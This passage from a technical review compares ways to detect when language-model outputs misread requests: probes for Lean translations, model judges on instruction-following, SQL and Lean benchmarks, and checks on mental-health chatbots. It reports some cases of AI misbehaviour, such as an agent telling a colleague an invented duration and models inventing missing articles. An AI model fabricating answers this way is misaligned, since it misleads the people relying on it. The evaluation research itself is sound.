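All three measures did well on multiplication but were close to chance when the subjects were mixed, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 2 in one subject, while in another they score 5 and 6. AUROC is 1 within each subject. When the subjects are mixed, the wrong answer that scores 2 is ranked as safer than the correct one that scores 5, so only three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, and AUROC falls to 0.75.

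Yeats and colleagues found a remedy that works for numbers. They changed the number in each answer by 1, 2 and 5 in both directions, recalculated the score each time, and measured how far the original score stood out from the others. On the mixed subjects, this raised AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.96, even for the smallest errors. A developer could check "CPU use below 40%" the same way by trying 39% and 41%. The remedy would not help with omissions, such as a missing CPU limit, because there is no number to vary.

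The measures also detected different kinds of error. On the mixed subjects, the hidden score and attention score detected cut-off answers with an AUROC of 0.83, while matrix entropy reached 0.39. On conflicting answers, matrix entropy reached 1.00 and the other two were below 0.1. A single average would hide these differences. The values are somewhat optimistic because each is the best across the model's 32 layers.

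In slides on the same work, Yeats and colleagues apply a related method to tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other programs. Writing a tool call is similar to turning a request into a configuration. Classifiers trained on the internal states of 15 models detected incorrect calls with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.92. The slides give no results for tools that were not in a classifier's training data, and the results on mixed subjects give reason to expect lower performance on them.

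Marín found that embedding results also varied widely between subjects. The encoder preferred the correct answer 88% of the time when the wrong explanation brought in words from a neighbouring topic, such as an account of gene editing that describes protein folding. This fell to 57% when answers followed a fixed template and only the details were wrong, as in technical specifications. A configuration follows a stricter template than any of these answers, because its field names stay the same and only the values change.

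A single benchmark can also make a method look better or worse than it is. Marín proposes a measure that compares the direction from a question's embedding to its answer's embedding with the average direction for verified answers. Its AUROC was 0.24 higher than an entailment classifier's on expert-checked claims, but 0.13 lower on the WikiBio biographies.

### Mathematical statements and Lean code

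The planted errors most like misread requests come from formal mathematics. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested checks on translations of mathematical statements from English into the language of the Lean proof checker. Like a configuration, a translation can be valid code and still differ in meaning from the original.

One example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A correct translation states that there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. A faulty one states that for every y there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x). The faulty version is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts it and a program can prove it, but it doesn't state that f has a maximum.

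Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark, DriftBench, has 2,183 pairs of English statements and Lean translations according to the paper's text, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 2,132. They planted errors in correct translations by applying fixed rules, such as swapping "for every" and "there is" or dropping a hypothesis.

Their own method checks a translation with probes, which are short test statements. A language model reads the English statement and writes some probes that should follow from it and some that should not. The system translates the probes into Lean, and a proof program tries to determine which of them follow from the candidate translation. Any mismatch is evidence of an error. The two-way version also tests which probes imply the candidate.

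General probes cover special cases and edge cases. For targeted probes, a rule first introduces a specific error into the English statement, such as a dropped hypothesis. The language model then writes probes that hold for only one of the two versions.

The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of about 3% (2% for the check that Lean accepts the code). In back-translation, a model turns the Lean code back into English for comparison with the original. One example of a wrong type is a variable that stands for whole numbers instead of real numbers.

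| Check | All errors | Swapped quantifiers | Dropped hypothesis | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 11.4% | 7% | 5% | 31% |
| A program can prove it | 41.2% | 46% | 62% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| Judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| General probes | 83.2% | 89% | 88% | 55% |
| Targeted probes | 89.6% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

On the remaining type of error, targeted probes caught 91% and the judge caught 64%. Another check measured how much the wording of each translation overlapped with an expert-verified reference answer. It caught only 30.1% of the errors, about half as many as back-translation, which needs no reference answer.

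In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's tests, a good translation program got 19.4% of statements wrong, or 194 in every 1,000. If the rates in the table held for these errors, the judge would miss 71 of them and targeted probes would miss 20, and each method would raise about 24 false alarms. The probes need about 13 times as much computation as the judge. Choosing the most informative probes first reduces this to about four times, with almost no loss of accuracy.

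Targeted probes had an advantage in this test, because the rules that guided them introduce the same types of error as the rules that produced the benchmark. General probes lacked this advantage and still caught 20 percentage points more than the judge, so most of the gain seems to come from testing consequences with a proof program.

Testing in only one direction lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.80. This agrees with the earlier argument that a one-way entailment test misses either stricter or looser readings. However, the directions are reversed here, because a theorem that loses a hypothesis claims more than the original, while a request that loses a requirement demands less. Exactly what the two-way version did is also unclear, because the published algorithm only tests what follows from the candidate.

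### Naturally generated translations

Mohammad and Sheikh also tested 384 language-model translations with no planted errors. Two experts labelled them independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The probes agreed with the experts at 0.77 and the judge at 0.58.

The probes therefore agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the judge also did worse than the probes on errors that were not planted. Kappa combines missed errors and false alarms in one number, so it can't show whether the probes still caught about 90% of errors. On these translations, 63% of the probes' false alarms occurred because the proof program ran out of time before settling a question. In a separate sample of 400 machine translations, the four types of planted error covered 94% of the errors that people found, which suggests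 that the rules plant realistic kinds of error.

Probes can also miss real errors. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A homomorphism is a map that preserves the group's operation. Its kernel is trivial if only the neutral element maps to the neutral element, and it is injective if no two elements map to the same one. The translation replaced groups with monoids, a more general structure whose elements need not have inverses. Every probe gave the expected result, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that no proof could reveal.

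The translated statement is false. The non-negative whole numbers form a monoid under addition, and so do pairs of them. The map that sends (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A probe with this example would have exposed the error.

*The Faithfulness Gap* is a workshop paper and contains other mistakes. Its abstract says that checking whether Lean accepts the code detects 41.2% of errors, but the results table gives 41.2% for provability and 11.4% for Lean's acceptance. The large gap between the probes and the judge is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

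### How far the results carry over to requests

A developer could adapt probes to configurations without a proof program, by using test cases. Each case describes a possible placement of the billing service, and the developer compares whether the request and the configuration would allow it. In both of these cases, the service runs on an edge node with 60 GB of storage:

| Test case | Request | CPU limit dropped | Region: EU added | CPU above 40% |
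|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node in the US, CPU use 30% | allowed | allowed | **not allowed** | **not allowed** |
| Node in the EU, CPU use 70% | not allowed | **allowed** | not allowed | **allowed** |

The verdicts in bold differ from the request's, and together the two cases expose all three misreadings. An ordinary program can work out what a configuration allows, so the time limits that caused most of the probes' false alarms in Lean would rarely matter. The cases test what the configuration does, so differences in wording between the request and the JSON don't affect the result.

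Someone still has to work out what the request allows. If a language model does this, it may repeat the translator's mistake, and the test cases will then fail to catch it. Neither case would reveal a change from 50 GB to 60 GB, because both nodes have exactly 60 GB. Detecting that change would require a case where a node has 55 GB.

Mathematical statements are also more precise than most requests. Mathematicians try to state every condition of a theorem, and experts can usually agree on what it says. The billing request doesn't say whether the CPU limit applies to the average or to every moment, so some test cases have no correct verdict. DriftBench's detection rates are therefore likely to be too high for ambiguous requests. In those cases, the developer could show the operator the placement and ask whether it is acceptable, which may be easier to answer than how to define the limit.

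## Model judges compared with people on following instructions

When a model's response has no planted errors, people have to read it and decide whether it does what the request asked. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare model judges with human verdicts of this kind. Most of the responses are prose, but the judge has to compare them with a list of requirements, much as it would compare a reading of the request.

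### FaithQA: conditions to meet and articles that are missing

Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems, to provoke misreadings. GPT-4 wrote the problems and people checked them. About a quarter test for omissions, either by asking a factual question with several conditions or by requesting a story or poem that must meet a list of requirements. One problem asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o named Ferdinand Magellan, even though it mentioned in the same sentence that he came from Portugal.

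The other 15,068 problems leave out something the task depends on. For example, one task is to explain how an article contradicts a second and supports a third, but the prompt includes only two of them. A good response points out the gap or declines to answer. The models often invented the missing article or changed the task. In another example, GPT-4o was told to assess how well a response answered a query, but was not given the query. It assessed how well the response summarised an article instead.

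Hao and colleagues tested seven models on samples of these problems. Depending on the model and task, 4% to 29% of responses were perfect on the tasks with missing material, and 7% to 60% were perfect on the omission tasks. The models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

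Hao and colleagues also used an automatic score to identify perfect responses. They compared that score with human grades only on the omission tasks, so the range of 4% to 29% is based on a measure they did not validate for missing material.

More requirements usually made the tasks harder. GPT-4o's share of perfect stories fell from 53% with up to four requirements to 22% with more than four. Hao and colleagues describe a consistent decline on factual questions too, but Llama 3 70B did better on the harder questions in two of three subjects.

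Hao and colleagues also tested whether a fact check could catch these errors. They report the share of imperfect answers that are factually accurate, which on the easier history questions is 30% for GPT-4o and 72% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. By that definition, a fact check would find an error in 70% of GPT-4o's imperfect answers and 28% of GPT-4o-mini's. Yet they conclude that fact checks become less effective as models grow. That conclusion would fit if the figures were the share of imperfect answers that contain a factual error, so either the definition or the conclusion is probably wrong.

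### How the Constraint Score works

The score that Hao and colleagues used, the Constraint Score, has a language model grade a response one requirement at a time:

1. The model checks that the request includes all the material it refers to. If something is missing, the model asks for it and stops.
2. It identifies the subject, action and context of the request and splits the request into single constraints.
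3. It sorts the constraints by priority. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else is optional.
4. A second prompt asks whether the response satisfies each constraint, yes or no.
5. The satisfied constraints count towards the score with a weight of 3 if mandatory, 2 if important and 1 if optional.

If a request has m mandatory, i important and o optional constraints, and the response satisfies m′, i′ and o′ of them, the score is

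CS = 10 × (3m′ + 2i′ + o′) / (3m + 2i + o)

For the billing request, the model might extract three mandatory constraints (the action is to run something, the thing to run is the billing service, and the location is an edge node) and two important ones (at least 50 GB of storage and CPU use below 40%). Each mandatory constraint has a weight of 3 and each important one a weight of 2, so the total weight is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13.

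| Reading | Weight satisfied | Constraint Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13 | 10 |
| CPU limit dropped | 11 | 8.5 |
| CPU use above 40% | 11 | 8.5 |
| Edge node dropped | 10 | 7.7 |
| Region: EU added | 13 | 10 |

The reading with the invented region gets full marks because the formula only measures whether the response meets the constraints in the request. To catch invented details, a developer would also have to run the comparison in the other direction, as with the entailment test.

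An omission can also go unnoticed in a long request because of the weights. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence. If the request had ten quantities instead of two, the total weight would be 29, and a reading that left out the CPU limit would still score 9.3. A developer who wants to catch every omission would need to flag any score below 10, and the weights would then make no difference.

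### The comparison with human grades

Hao and colleagues had five paid students grade 1,000 responses to the omission tasks, half of them factual and half creative. They compared these grades with the Constraint Score and with a judge that gave one overall grade from 1 to 10. The mean squared error against the human grades was 0.50 for the Constraint Score and 4.72 for the overall judge. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

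The overall judge's main fault was inconsistency, though Hao and colleagues call it biased. It graded 0.73 points too low on average, but the square of that, 0.53, is only about a ninth of its error of 4.72. The rest came from grading some responses too high and others too low, which a developer can't fix by adding a constant. The Constraint Score was 0.47 points too high on average, which suggests that it counted some unmet requirements as met.

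However, the test favoured the Constraint Score because the students calculated the same score by hand, after splitting each request into constraints and sorting these into the same three priorities. A judge could find every flaw the students found and still have a large error if it deducted a different number of points. The published prompt for the overall judge also includes instructions to list the constraints and note which ones the response meets. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring formula rather than from grading one requirement at a time.

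### Verdicts on single requirements

Comparing verdicts on each requirement avoids this problem because no formula turns them into a grade. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a small model responded to 141 instructions, and people labelled each of the 653 requirements as met, partly met or unmet. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label 85.8% of the time. But 555 of the requirements were met, so a program that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time, more often than eight of the eleven judge set-ups.

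The judges were still more useful than such a program, which would never catch a violation. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives the rare labels as much weight as the common one. The program would score 0.31 on this measure, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.64.

Some of the judges' errors were false alarms. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got about 147 labels wrong. Only 98 requirements were partly met or unmet, so at least 49 of its errors must have been on the 555 that were met, or 9% of them. False alarms add up over a whole request, because each requirement is another chance for one. If a judge wrongly flags 9% of met requirements and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one requirement in 38% of correct readings with five requirements.

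Judges had the most trouble with partly met requirements, and most judges usually labelled these as met. In a configuration, a partly met requirement could be a CPU limit that covers only one of the service's two processes.

Some judges also gave inconsistent verdicts when Lee and colleagues ran each one five times on the same requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave differing verdicts on 3% of the requirements, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but made repeated verdicts less consistent for three of them.

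Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, add a human baseline. Their benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models, and college students labelled most of the requirements as met or broken. A different group of people then graded the responses in the same way as the judges. These are the F1 scores for the two labels:

| Grader | Requirements met | Requirements broken |
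|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 |

A check for misreadings has to find broken requirements, and the graders differ much more in how well they do this than in how well they recognise met ones. Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to the human baseline. That baseline was far from perfect, even though two people graded each response and an inspector resolved disagreements.

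Wen and colleagues also compared grading by requirement with overall grading. Model judges ranked several responses to the same instruction, and Kendall's tau measured how closely the judges' ranking matched the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.57 by checking requirements and 0.51 by comparing whole responses. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, reached 0.42 by checking requirements and 0.27 by comparing whole responses.

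This supports the approach behind the Constraint Score without relying on its weights. However, the human ranking also came from verdicts on single requirements, which again favours judges that work this way. The judges used checklists that people had corrected, which a live system would not have.

### Types of requirement

Wen and colleagues report that model judges agreed with people most often on numbers and format. The judges had more trouble with style and with suitability for a particular situation, where they fell furthest behind people. They also did worse when an instruction linked requirements in a chain or made the requirements depend on a choice between options.

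The result for numbers is encouraging for configurations, which are mostly numerical limits and fixed fields. But a rule such as "If CPU use exceeds 80%, add a server, otherwise send an alert" is closer to the harder kind of instruction.

Lee and colleagues report the judges' consistency, but not their accuracy, for each type of judgement. For several commercial models, verdicts on faithfulness to a supplied text were among the least stable when the researchers reworded the response or rearranged the prompt. Checking an interpretation against the original request is the same type of judgement.

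*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check simpler requirements and GPT-4o-mini to judge those about meaning, business and law, which call for some expertise. On 250 responses, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with one expert was 0.82, while that expert's agreement with a second was 0.94. If these figures are shares of matching verdicts, the model disagreed with the first expert three times as often as the second expert did, though the paper treats the result as high reliability.

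*SEQUOR* (2026) also concludes that models can judge single requirements reliably, but its test was probably easier because the violations were deliberate. Models wrote one answer meant to satisfy a requirement and another meant to break it, and people inspected only some of the answers.

### Judges and specialists in mental health

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested judges on chatbot replies about mental health. Three people from different groups, including clinicians, patients and carers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 replies and omissions in 124 of 3,368.

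In this study, an omission is the absence of something a good reply needs, whether or not the user asked for it. In one example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend but gives no crisis line. The missing content resembles the defaults that a network engineer would expect in a configuration.

The judges rated the severity of errors from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the threshold for a flag at 2, the lowest value they tried. The researchers reported the detection rates below, and the false alarm rates are calculated from other figures they reported.

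| Judge | Hallucinations: detection rate | Hallucinations: false alarm rate | Omissions: detection rate | Omissions: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3% | 71.8% | 51% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 2% | 85.6% | 76% |

The judges underrated hallucinations so much that they missed about 85% or more of them even at the lowest threshold. For omissions, they did only somewhat better than flagging at random. They caught a much larger share of these errors, but they also flagged more than half of the replies that had no omissions, and their detection rates were only 10 to 21 percentage points above their false alarm rates. The result for o3 is uncertain because the paper's text gives it a 100% detection rate for omissions.

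The labels may also be a poor measure of clinical judgement. Hussain and colleagues had 233 people grade samples individually and kept the 55 whose F1 against the agreed labels was at least 0.2. The average F1 was 0.536. Licensed mental-health providers scored 0.426 and members of the general public scored 0.667, though there were only nine providers.

Hussain and colleagues had more success when they asked a model narrower questions, such as whether a reply invents a name or sounds professional, and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.717 for detecting hallucinations. But another classifier that used only features such as length, punctuation and hedging words reached 0.661, so the replies with hallucinations may have differed in style from the others, as in HaluEval.

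### Conversations with real users

Most of these benchmarks use instructions that people wrote or checked to test models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses 400 conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, contains 800 questions with answers, and annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the answers.

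AuthenHallu labels conflicts with the user's input separately. They account for 85 of the 251 hallucinations, compared with 157 conflicts with facts and 9 with the earlier conversation. Overall, about one answer in nine failed to fit what the user had asked. Not all of these are misreadings in the usual sense. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamine and got a description of the drug, which may have been a way of avoiding the question.

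Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64. It caught 65% of the hallucinations and, based on its other scores, flagged about 17% of the remaining answers. A majority vote among several models did not improve on this, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on shared errors. The annotators' labels had an average F1 of 0.74 when compared with one another, so the judge was not far below the agreement between people.

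These detection results combine all three kinds of hallucination, so they don't show how many of the 85 input conflicts the judges caught. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues told the models that an answer contained a hallucination and asked which kind it was. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an F1 of 0.60 on conflicts with the input and 0.79 on conflicts with facts. Three of the other five models also did better on conflicts with facts, while the two Qwen models did better on input conflicts.

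The benchmark leaves out conversations about writing stories or code because Ren and colleagues found them hard to grade objectively. Requests for code are probably the most similar to requests for a configuration.

### Judging what an agent does

Agents are language models that operate other software step by step, so a misreading can lead directly to a wrong action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague to approve taking some code repositories offline. The colleague asked how long this would last. The agent's instructions gave no duration, but it answered that the work should take one to two weeks.

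To test many models on the same decision, Zhang and colleagues save everything the agent has seen before that decision and ask each model for the next step. A judge model, o4-mini, reads each model's reasoning and action. The judge gives 0 for a hallucinated action, 2 for a faithful one and 1 for anything in between, such as searching aimlessly for a button that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues compared this judge with human labels on 160 actions, spread roughly evenly over the three scores. It matched the human label 75.6% of the time and recognised 78.9% of the hallucinated actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89.5% of them with the same prompts. For this validation, they don't report a false alarm rate, how many people did the labelling, or how often those people agreed.

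Some of the disagreement between model judges and people may be random. When Zhang and colleagues ran o4-mini again with random sampling, it matched its own earlier scores only 82% to 85% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a separate judge prompt for each type of situation, explaining what could go wrong in it. The prompt for the colleague's question, for example, includes the fact that the agent doesn't have the answer and should admit it. In a live check, an operator's request would come with no such explanation, so the judge would first have to identify which part of it the model was likely to misread.

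## Model judges compared with experts on database queries and formal mathematics

A judge that grades prose has to interpret both the request and the answer. When a model turns a request into a database query or a Lean statement, the output has an exact meaning, so only the request is open to interpretation. A program can confirm that the output is well formed, and the judge then only has to decide whether it matches the request. Researchers can measure how well judges do this because experts have labelled thousands of such outputs.

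### Valid queries that answer a different question

In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of one model that translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On BIRD, a widely used benchmark, 658 of the model's 667 wrong queries were valid SQL that did not match the question. Database software rejects queries with bad syntax, but, as *PV-SQL* (2026) points out, a query that ignores one of the user's conditions needs a separate check.

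In one example from NL2SQL-BUGs, a user asks for students who have no friends. The right query takes the list of all students and uses the SQL word EXCEPT to remove those who have friends. The model wrote INTERSECT, which keeps only the names that appear on both lists. Suppose the students are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the first two have friends:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| All students EXCEPT students with friends | Chloe |
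| All students INTERSECT students with friends | Ana, Ben |

Both queries run and return plausible names, but the second returns exactly the wrong students.

A wrong query can also return the right rows by chance. If a user asks for courses with more than 30 students and the query looks for at least 30, the result is right until some course has exactly 30. Liu, Shen and colleagues define such queries as errors. However, they labelled queries mainly by comparing each query's results with those of a reference query, so their benchmark may count some of these errors as correct and mark a judge wrong for flagging them.

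### Detecting an error and naming it

The NL2SQL-BUGs benchmark has 1,019 correct queries and 999 wrong ones. Six models judged each query using the question and a description of the database, but no reference answer. Their average accuracy was 75.16%, where guessing would give about 50%. The detection and false alarm rates below follow from the recall figures that Liu, Shen and colleagues report.

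| Judge | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 85% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8% | 67% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 86% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 85% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.4% | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 82% | 39% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. If a quarter of all queries were wrong, about 47% of the queries GPT-4o flagged would actually be wrong, compared with 62% of those Gemini flagged, but Gemini would miss twice as many errors.

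The models were much worse at naming the type of error. The benchmark has 31 types, and three of them correspond closely to an omission, a wrong value and an invention:

| Error in a condition | Cases in which the judge named it (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| The query drops a stated condition | 36–71% |
| The query gets a stated condition wrong | 24–45% |
| The query adds a condition | 10–31% |

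No model ever recognised when a query used the wrong type of join, the operation that combines two tables. The wrong type can, for example, leave students who have taken no courses out of a list that should include them.

A judge can flag a query as wrong without naming the error correctly, so these figures are not detection rates. *Why, Where, How* (2026) examined 549 of the wrong queries and found that only 20% had a single error, so a judge may also notice one error and overlook another. *DataTrace* (2026) interprets the results to mean that models "know something is wrong but not why". A system that uses the judge's explanation to repair a query could therefore change the wrong part.

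Simple rules can cover some of the gaps. The models named errors with DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, in at most 7% of cases. PV-SQL looks for words such as "unique" or "different" in the question and checks that the query contains DISTINCT or an equivalent. A rule like this still misses other errors in the same query. One question in the Spider benchmark asks for the different addresses where students live. The benchmark's own query would pass because it contains DISTINCT, but it counts the distinct addresses instead of listing them.

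### A judge in daily use

The models tested in NL2SQL-BUGs date from 2024 and early 2025. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) tested newer models in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, using a system in industrial use that writes questions and SQL queries about a table of telecom customers. At the last stage, a judge receives the question, the query, a description of the table and the first ten rows of the result, but no reference answer.

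Analysts had noticed that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was rejecting good queries for poor reasons. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random. The table gives each judge's agreement with these labels as kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Mostly flagged queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
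| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

On the random queries, the two researchers had agreed at 0.87 before discussing their differences, so the two best judges matched the final labels about as well as they had matched each other's. These results are much better than the older ones, but the task was also easier. A model had written all the questions, which concerned a single table, and most of the queries had already passed a filter that required at least two of three models to get the same result.

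A model judge can itself misread a request, as GPT-4o-mini's false alarms show. It flagged 77% of the correct queries in the first set, and about two-thirds of these false alarms came from the same misreading. One column of the table contains the codes A to E and z. When E or z appeared in the results, the judge complained that the query had failed to exclude invalid grades, although the codes were valid and the question had not asked to exclude anything.

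Removing the result rows from the prompt cut the false alarm rate to 7%, but the judge then missed 60% of the wrong queries. Three other prompts also removed most of the false alarms but made the judge miss more errors. The best prompt raised kappa to 0.37, about half the value the stronger models reached with the original prompt.

Adding a second judge helped only if the second judge was good. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger model was right on 142 of them. With three strong judges, accepting only unanimous verdicts raised kappa to 0.79 but left about 10% of the queries for people to decide. A majority vote on all the queries reached a kappa of 0.73, hardly better than the best single judge.

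### Errors in the reference queries

A model judge can be very accurate when it has a reference answer. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a judge compared the results of each generated query with those of a reference query. It caught 74 of 78 wrong queries and flagged none of the 157 correct ones. The human checkers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

A model judge that relies on reference queries needs them to be right, and some of those in BIRD are wrong. Liu, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o check them, then reviewed by hand the ones it flagged. They confirmed 106 errors, or 6.91% of the development set. For example, one question asks in which race the fastest first lap took place, but the reference query returns a time in milliseconds. The true number may be higher, because people reviewed only the queries that GPT-4o had flagged.

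Liu, Wu and Fang found a much higher error rate in the reference queries for BIRD's 106 finance questions, which AgentNLQ also used. At least one of their four judges flagged 65 of the queries. The researchers classified 27 as wrong, 16 as answers to ambiguous questions and 22 as false alarms. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27, so between 22% and 25% of the reference queries appear to be wrong. One of them returns the youngest customer instead of the oldest.

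Qwen3.6-27B caught 85% of the 27 errors, but this figure is probably too high because the 27 exclude any error that all four judges missed.

*SALUS* (2026) attributes the wide range of reported error rates to differences in method and in what researchers count as an error. In one disputed example from Spider, a question asks for countries with a greater surface area than "any country in Europe". The reference query finds countries larger than the smallest one in Europe. Liu, Shen and colleagues call this an error and say the comparison should be with the largest, but "any" can be read either way.

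### Lean statements that compile but say something else

Translating mathematics into Lean raises the same problem. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and had several systems translate them, but not prove them. These textbooks have no reference translations, and a statement can have several correct translations.

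An output was accepted if it compiled and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The researchers' own system, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that can search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements and was accepted for 57.7%. Three reviewers then examined all 67 outputs that had compiled but been rejected by the judges, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

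One of these translations concerns the claim that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's library defines their inverse as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the Lean version without containing the identity. This makes the Lean statement false, although it follows the English closely. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

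Much of the gap came from the agent's attempts to make its code compile. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 without any tools with a version that could only read the compiler's messages:

| | Without compiler messages | With compiler messages |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and accepted | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but rejected | 9 | 76 |

The messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations but also produced far more valid code that the judges rejected. A developer whose system rewrites a configuration until it passes a syntax check could see the same effect. A high number of attempts is a useful warning sign. Across the versions with access to the messages, 83% of outputs from runs of one or two steps were accepted, compared with 11% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

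### How often people agreed with the judges

To test the judges on another system, Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers grade how Harmonic's Aristotle system translated 60 randomly chosen statements. The reviewers didn't know the judges' grades. One output was missing, and the acceptance rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of the other 59 (91.5%). People confirmed 95.7% of the acceptances, both for Aristotle and in a separate sample of the agent's outputs, but only 76.9% of the rejections for Aristotle and 80.6% for the agent.

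The 91.5% figure overstates the judges' performance on this sample. Six of the 59 outputs did not compile, so no judge was needed to reject them. Of the 53 that compiled, people considered 47 faithful. The judges agreed with people on 48 of the 53, one more than if they had accepted everything that compiled. They caught four of the six unfaithful translations and wrongly rejected three faithful ones.

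The agent's outputs are a better test because more of them were wrong. If 95.7% of all 131 accepted outputs were faithful, the results were roughly:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Faithful | 13 | 125 | 138 |

This gives a detection rate of about 90% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. The judges were right about 91% of the time, compared with about 70% if they had accepted everything.

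This calculation needs human labels for both accepted and rejected outputs. Some of the same researchers had earlier checked only the accepted ones. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) report that an expert agreed with 97.8% of 138 acceptances by the judges. That result can't show how many good translations the judges rejected, and the expert had seen the judges' scores.

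The human labels are also uncertain. In the test on Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the outputs. Lean later showed that the reviewers' majority vote had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the two audits.

### Better translators and less useful flags

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two models released after GPT-5.2. With a single attempt and no tools, they produced code that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model. It had accepted only 21% when it made the translations itself in the same way.

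The judge rejected 54 of the new models' outputs that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed these rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its findings. They attributed only four rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to flaws in the textbook statements and seven to a mixture of the last two.

This is the base-rate effect from the earlier example of 1,000 requests. Let e be the share of compiling outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and f its false alarm rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is

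e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10%, this share is 79% when 30% of outputs are wrong, and only 8% when 1% are wrong. The measured results follow the same pattern:

| Translator | Outputs that are wrong | GPT-5.2's rejections that are real errors | GPT-5.2's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | about 30% | 83% | about 8% |
| Aristotle | 11% | 80% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.4% | 10% | about 12% |
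| GPT-6 Astra | at least 0.5% | 4% | about 11% |

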